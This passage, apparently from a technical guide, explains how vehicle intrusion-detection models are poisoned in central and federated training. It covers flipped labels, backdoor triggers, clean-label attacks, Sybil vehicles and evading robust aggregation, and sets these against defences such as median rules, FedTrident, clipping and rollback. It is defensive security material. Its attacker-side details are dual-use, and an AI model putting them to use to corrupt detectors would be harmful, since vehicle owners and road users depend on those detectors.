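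The next step is to limit how far one update can move the detector. In the worked example, a limit of 0.5 units per weekly update would stretch the 29-unit shift from 100 seconds to 58 weeks. The attacker would still succeed eventually, so the detector also needs a limit on its total distance from the last version a person approved. If that limit is 2 units, the fifth full-size update in the same direction has to wait for approval. These figures are only illustrative, and real limits have to allow for the largest legitimate change engineers expect, such as the difference between summer and winter.

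A frozen copy of the last approved detector should run on the same data as the retrained one. Its alarms don't have to stop the car or reach an analyst immediately, but analysts should investigate if the two detectors increasingly disagree. Comparing parts of the machine can help explain the disagreement. In the Fiat, the voltages of all six ECUs drifted similarly, with an average correlation of 87%. The poisoning attack distorts the fingerprint of only one ECU, so an ECU that drifts on its own is suspicious unless repair records show that a mechanic replaced it. Neither study tested this check, which would have to allow for normal differences between ECUs.

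Before the new detector goes into service, the team tests it on stored recordings of attacks and harmless drives that were kept out of its training data. It should detect at least as many attacks of each type as the frozen version, without more false alarms. Testing on stored attacks won't reveal a backdoor if they lack its trigger, so testers should also add rare combinations of signals to them and check whether detection suddenly drops. They could try all 4,096 combinations of twelve on-off signals, but only a sample if there are hundreds of signals.

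A person then approves or rejects the update, based on the test results and whether the change has a plausible explanation, such as a new software version. This is practical for a detector that the manufacturer trains centrally a few times a year, but not for voltage fingerprints, because 100,000 cars that retrain daily would need 100,000 decisions a day. Those cars have to apply the limits automatically and request human review only when they reach one.

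Finally, the team installs the update in a small number of cars first and keeps all earlier versions so that it can restore one if needed. If analysts discover in June that an attacker entered a car in March, every version trained since March may contain some of the drift the attacker introduced. They should restore a version from before March, remove the attacker's access, and only then let the detector learn again.

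## Protecting detectors trained on data from many machines

A detector trained on one car's data covers only the roads, weather and attacks that car has encountered. Training on data from a whole fleet fills many of the gaps but also lets an attacker who has compromised one vehicle influence the detector in all the others.

### Pooled recordings or pooled updates

In central training, vehicles upload their recordings and the manufacturer trains one detector on all of them. In federated learning, each vehicle trains a copy of the detector on its own recordings and shares only the resulting changes, called an update. A server usually combines the updates. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) studies a version without a server, in which vehicles exchange their trained models directly with neighbours in radio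 range.

| | Central training | Federated, with a server | Federated, without a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the raw data | The manufacturer | Only the vehicle that recorded them | Only the vehicle that recorded them |
| What a compromised vehicle can falsify | Its recordings | Its recordings, labels and update | Its recordings, labels and model |
| What others can inspect | Recordings, labels and their origin | Updates | Neighbours' models |
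| Who could corrupt the whole detector at once | Whoever controls the data store or the training software | Whoever controls the server | No single party |

Federated learning can greatly reduce mobile data use, because vehicles send a detector's adjustable numbers, or parameters, instead of raw traffic. The detector in Demir and colleagues' study has about 7,100 parameters, which take up 29 kB, while an hour of traffic on one CAN bus takes up 115 MB. Federated learning also keeps journeys private, though not perfectly. In its classification of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites research that reconstructed training data from a network's parameters.

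The drawback for security is that nobody outside the vehicle can check the data. An analyst can open an odd-looking recording that is stored centrally, compare it with repair records and correct its label, but an odd-looking update is only thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning.

### One federated round

Liu and Papadimitratos (2026), in *FedTrident*, trained a classifier that recognises road conditions in camera images. It is not an attack detector, but the training procedure is typical. In their simulation of 100 vehicles, each round had four steps:

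1. The server picks 20 vehicles at random and sends them the current model.
2. Each vehicle trains the model on its own labelled images, going through them three times.
3. Each vehicle returns its changed model over an encrypted connection, with a certificate proving that it is a registered vehicle.
4. The server averages the 20 models, and the result becomes the current model for the next round.

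Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50 and three vehicles return 0.52, 0.54 and 0.62. Their updates are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.12, which average 0.06, so the new value is 0.56. After 60 such rounds, data from nearly every vehicle has influenced the model.

The usual method gives more weight to vehicles that report having more data, but the server cannot verify the reported amounts. If nine vehicles report 1,000 images each and a tenth falsely claims 91,000, the tenth gets 91% of the weight. Liu and Papadimitratos therefore gave every vehicle the same weight.

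### Flipped labels

The simplest way to poison training is to change labels, for example by marking attacks as harmless. Liu and Papadimitratos had 30 of the 100 vehicles relabel one hazardous road condition as a safe one. The table shows the effect on one of the six networks they tested.

| Relabelled images | Overall accuracy | Hazard recognised | Hazard mistaken for the safe condition |
|---|---|---|---|
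| Water as dry road | 85% → 73% | 72% → 45% | 6% → 31% |
| Gravel as asphalt | 80% → 70% | 82% → 35% | 3% → 44% |
| Severely uneven as smooth | 75% → 69% | 68% → 47% | 10% → 50% |

In the last case, overall accuracy fell by less than six points, which a manufacturer might attribute to a difficult batch of images, but the classifier had started to classify half of the severely uneven roads as smooth.

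Demir and colleagues tested label flipping on an attack detector. They used the VeReMi Extension, the simulated V2X dataset described earlier, and trained vehicles to recognise senders that flood the network with messages. Of the 100 vehicles, 94 had data. The simulated attacker chose the vehicles with the most connections to others and relabelled half or all of their attack messages as harmless.

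| Vehicles attacked | Attack labels flipped | Attack messages detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Half | 54% | 25% |
| 25 | All | 45% | 25% |
| 47 | Half | 45% | 22% |
| 47 | All | 33% | 19% |
| 70 | Half | 32% | 16% |
| 70 | All | 15% | 9% |

As poisoning gets stronger, the detector labels fewer messages as attacks, so its false-positive rate falls. This can make a poisoned detector look better than a clean one. One vehicle that trained its detector alone on correct labels detected 77% of attack messages, with a false-positive rate of 17%. With half of its attack labels flipped, it detected 46%, with a false-positive rate of 5%. If 1% of messages on the road were attacks, poisoning would raise the detector's accuracy from 83% to 94%.

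### Backdoors, and how sharing spreads them

Demir and colleagues also planted a backdoor. The trigger was a particular position in the message, and the altered training messages that contained it were labelled "harmless". In a vehicle that trained alone, altering 10% of the training messages made the detector miss 94% of attack messages with the trigger, up from 1.5%. It missed 26% of attack messages without the trigger, almost the same as the 27% before poisoning, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

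In shared training, poisoning 10 vehicles made the detectors miss slightly more than 20% of triggered attacks, averaged over all vehicles. Reaching 90% took 70 poisoned vehicles. The researchers conclude that sharing makes the network much more resilient, because an attacker has to poison many vehicles to get the effect that poisoning one has when a vehicle learns alone.

That is true for an attacker who wants to fool one particular vehicle, but the average across the fleet suggests something different. If all 94 vehicles learned alone and behaved like the one in the test, poisoning 10 of them would hide about 11% of triggered attacks on average, and poisoning 70 would hide about 70%. Both figures are lower than with sharing. The same rough calculation for label flipping also favours separate learning. Sharing seems to dilute the poison in the attacked vehicles but pass some of it to the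 clean ones. (The comparison is approximate, because the vehicle in the backdoor test was the most accurate of those that learned alone.)

The researchers tried two defences, both of which clean the training data before each vehicle uses it. The defence against flipped labels divides a vehicle's messages into two clusters and flags any message labelled "harmless" that lies closer to the centre of the malicious cluster. At the setting they used, it caught 78% of the poisoned messages but also flagged 27% of the clean ones. Because only 443 of the 1,582 messages were poisoned, nearly half of the flagged messages were clean. This version also used the correct labels from before the attack, which a real defender may not have.

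The software countered the backdoor by removing messages whose positions were unusually far from the median. This improved the detection of triggered attacks by 38.8% on average. But the researchers had it examine only the position fields, which their attack used. A defender who does not know the trigger would have to examine every field, and would probably discard many more clean messages.

### Poisoning that leaves the labels unchanged

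Checking labels does not stop attacks that leave the labels correct. Sagduyu and colleagues described such an attack on the same kind of detector. The attacker gives some features of harmless training messages extreme values typical of attacks but keeps the label "harmless", so the detector learns to accept those values. NIST considers such "clean-label" attacks realistic where the attacker can supply data but somebody else labels them, as a VSOC's analysts might.

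The researchers altered 10% of the harmless messages in each attacked vehicle. As they increased the number of attacked vehicles, accuracy on unaltered messages stayed nearly constant, but more attack messages with the same extreme values passed as harmless. Accuracy doesn't reflect this damage because the ordinary test messages rarely contain that combination of values.

It is unclear how well this would work on the road, because the researchers changed the features directly in the dataset. Some of those features come from comparing a message with what neighbouring vehicles report. A real attacker would have to send messages that produce the right values at the receiver and still do harm.

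Their defence looks for messages with the label "harmless" that resemble attacks. It adds up five signs of suspicion, each with its own weight:

- The message is closer to the average attack than to the average harmless message.
- Many of its features have values that are extreme even for attacks.
- Many of the 11 most similar messages have the label "malicious".
- The current detector strongly disagrees with the label.
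- Many nearly identical messages exist.

The software relabels the most suspicious messages as malicious, up to a set number, and removes some of the rest. In the experiments, this kept the attack's success rate low without reducing ordinary accuracy.

The first three signs require known malicious messages for comparison. Simulated datasets contain many, but most real cars have never recorded a confirmed attack. The manufacturer could send every vehicle a reference set of malicious messages, though the defence would then work best against attacks similar to those in the set. An uncompromised car that often brakes hard may also produce unusual messages, and relabelling them as malicious would train the detector to raise false alarms.

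The share of poisoned data also affects how well the defence works. The defence flags messages whose suspicion score is at least 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. If 10% of the messages labelled harmless from a vehicle are poisoned, their average score can be up to 3 standard deviations above the mean. At 20%, it can be at most 2, because the poisoned messages raise the mean and the standard deviation. The defence would probably miss many of them, so it would be safer to use a fixed mean and standard deviation calculated from trusted data.

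A more basic limitation is that the cleaning happens inside each vehicle. It can help if an attacker has only fed the vehicle false messages, but an attacker who controls the vehicle's training software can skip it.

Sagduyu and colleagues also used game theory to work out when defending is worthwhile. Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time without the defence and 10% with it. If costs are measured on a scale where a successful attack counts as 1, the defence is worth using against an attack that is sure to happen if it costs less than 0.7. If the attack costs 0.3, it is worthwhile only against an undefended fleet, so neither side has a fixed best choice. In equilibrium, the probability of an attack equals the defence's cost divided by 0.7, so a defence that costs 0.07 would reduce it to 10%. Real costs are hard to express in this way, but the model gives a reason to prefer low-cost defences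 that can run all the time.

### Replacing the average

A server can also limit the damage by taking the median of the updates to each parameter instead of the mean. Suppose that, for one parameter, eight vehicles send an update of 1 and two attackers send −9. The mean is (8 − 18)/10 = −1, so the attackers have reversed the direction of learning. The median, the middle value after sorting, is still 1.

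The table compares the mean and median with two other rules. The trimmed mean discards the two highest and two lowest values before averaging. Clipping first limits every update to between −2 and 2.

| Rule | 2 of 10 send −9 | 4 of 10 send −9 | 6 of 10 send −9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1 | −3 | −5 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | −9 |
| Trimmed mean | 1 | −2.3 | −5.7 |
| Mean after clipping | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

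In this example, attackers have no effect on the median until they are in the majority, and then they control it completely. Clipping limits how far they can move the model in one round, but never removes their influence.

Real updates contain thousands or millions of parameters, and the server can take the median of each parameter separately. Another rule, Krum, compares whole updates and keeps the one with the smallest total distance to the others. Medam's untested V2X proposal would use Krum and then the median.

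These rules work less well when honest updates differ. Suppose the eight honest vehicles send 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, so that their median is 1. Two attackers who send −9 lower the median to 0.85. If they both sent 0.6 instead, the median would be the same, and their updates would look honest. Such small shifts can add up over many rounds, like the slow drift in the previous section. NIST warns that determined attackers can get past robust aggregation rules by designing their updates to satisfy them.

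### Honest majorities, invented vehicles and unusual ones

Most of these rules assume that fewer than half of the participants are malicious. This has to be true in every round, and a round includes only some of the fleet. Attackers can therefore gain a majority in a round without taking over half the fleet, which would be very difficult if it meant 50,000 of 100,000 cars. If 30 of 100 vehicles are malicious and the server chooses 20 at random, the attackers have a majority in about 0.8% of rounds. Over 60 rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is about 40%, unless the server excludes some of the malicious vehicles along the way. Choosing more vehicles per round makes it much less likely.

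An attacker may also invent participants. If 1,000 honest vehicles take part and the attacker registers 1,001 imaginary ones, the attacker has a majority without taking over any real ones. This is the Sybil attack again, and it is harder to prevent when vehicles change pseudonyms. In Liu and Papadimitratos's design, the server can link a vehicle's contributions within one training run to recognise repeated misbehaviour, but cannot link them across runs.

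Robust rules can also discard updates from honest vehicles. In the example with eight updates of 1 and two of −9, the two outliers might come from honest cars in northern Norway whose wheels often slip on ice. The median would still be 1, so the detector would learn nothing from those cars and might raise false alarms in that region all winter. The manufacturer could combine updates separately for each region or vehicle type, but smaller groups are easier to take over, since six compromised vehicles are a majority in a group of ten.

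FedTrident, Liu and Papadimitratos's defence, is designed to distinguish attackers from unusual vehicles by examining only part of each update. It finds the two road conditions whose parameters changed most and differed most between vehicles, then sorts the updates into two clusters using only those parameters. It discards the denser cluster, on the assumption that attackers with the same goal send more similar updates than honest vehicles do. In tests with 30% malicious vehicles, it restored performance to about the level without an attack. Models trained with it recognised the attacked condition 9.5% better on average than those trained with the best of eight other methods.

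Because the software always forms two clusters, it may discard honest vehicles in a round without attackers. A rating system limits the effect of such mistakes. Each vehicle starts at 0.80, gains 0.05 when its update looks good, and loses 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45 for the first, second and third bad update in a row. One wrong verdict lowers the initial rating to 0.65, and three good rounds restore it. Three bad verdicts in a row lower it to zero, and the server excludes the vehicle. The method is for classifiers with labelled categories, so it would need changes to protect an autoencoder, which has none.

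### What the manufacturer can do

Official guidance supports several defences, though it addresses AI systems in general rather than vehicle fleets. The US National Security Agency wrote one of the two main documents, *AI Data Security* (2025), with other US agencies and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The other is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's supply-chain guidance (2025), which agencies from seven other countries support.

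The manufacturer should first make sure that each participant is a real vehicle and contributes only once per round. Certificates can do this if the certificate system prevents a vehicle from using several pseudonyms in the same round. NSA also recommends processing data in secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor. If a vehicle trained its detector in an enclave, an attacker who controlled another part of the vehicle could not easily alter the update, but could still supply false training data.

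The next defence is to limit each vehicle's influence, for example by weighting vehicles equally and clipping large updates. NIST notes that clipping usually reduces accuracy and gives only partial protection. If training is central, the manufacturer can randomly divide the fleet into ten groups, train a detector on each group's data and combine the detectors' outputs by vote. Three compromised vehicles can then corrupt at most three of the ten detectors. However, each detector learns from only a tenth of the data, which may contain few examples of a rare attack.

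Privacy measures can interfere with these checks. The NSA lists federated learning as a privacy technique and recommends combining it with secure multi-party computation, which can let a server calculate the sum of the updates without access to the individual ones. But a server that has only the sum cannot identify an outlier or rate the vehicle that sent it. The checks would have to run inside the protected computation, making it slower and more complicated.

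Every new version of the detector needs to be tested on data that the fleet cannot influence, such as recordings from the manufacturer's own test track. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a comparison is invalid if the reference data are also poisoned.

The team should report results separately for each vehicle type and each attack. Suppose 95% of the test recordings come from cars and 5% from vans, and the detector catches 90% of attacks on both. If poisoning reduces detection on vans to 30%, the overall rate falls only to 87%. A team that rejects a new version only if the overall rate drops by at least five points would approve this one. Separate results would show the drop for vans, provided the test contains enough attacks on them.

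FedTrident can reject a new model if recognition of the attacked condition falls by more than ten points in one round, but a loss of five points per round would never trigger that rule. Comparing each model with the last approved version instead would reveal the decline after three rounds, when the total loss reaches fifteen points. Such slow-drift poisoning is an exception to NSA's rule of thumb that gradual changes are more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack.

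If the new version passes, the team can sign it and release it in stages, as in the previous section, with each vehicle checking the signature before installation. The Australian guidance recommends a registry of tested and approved model versions. NIST (2026) has outlined more detailed security controls for organisations that use and adapt predictive models. These controls are part of a wider project, still in development, that NIST says will cover training data, test data and model weights.

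If a vehicle turns out to be compromised, the team must also remove its past contributions. After central training, the team can delete the vehicle's recordings and retrain. After federated training, the server can subtract the vehicle's updates if it has kept a running total for each vehicle. For example, if a vehicle's updates to one parameter add up to −45 and each round averaged updates from ten vehicles, the vehicle moved the parameter by −4.5, so the server adds 4.5. FedTrident uses this method. The correction is only approximate because the other vehicles trained on the poisoned model in later rounds, and their updates reflect it. Restoring a version from before the vehicle joined and repeating the later rounds without it removes its influence more completely but takes longer.

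After a detector misses an attack, analysts may also need to find out which training data caused the failure. NIST describes "poison forensics", a technique that traces such a failure back to the responsible training samples. In federated learning, those samples stay in the vehicles, which may already have overwritten them. A manufacturer could therefore ask a small random group of owners for permission to store or upload the recordings used to compute their cars' model updates, so that analysts have some raw data to examine.
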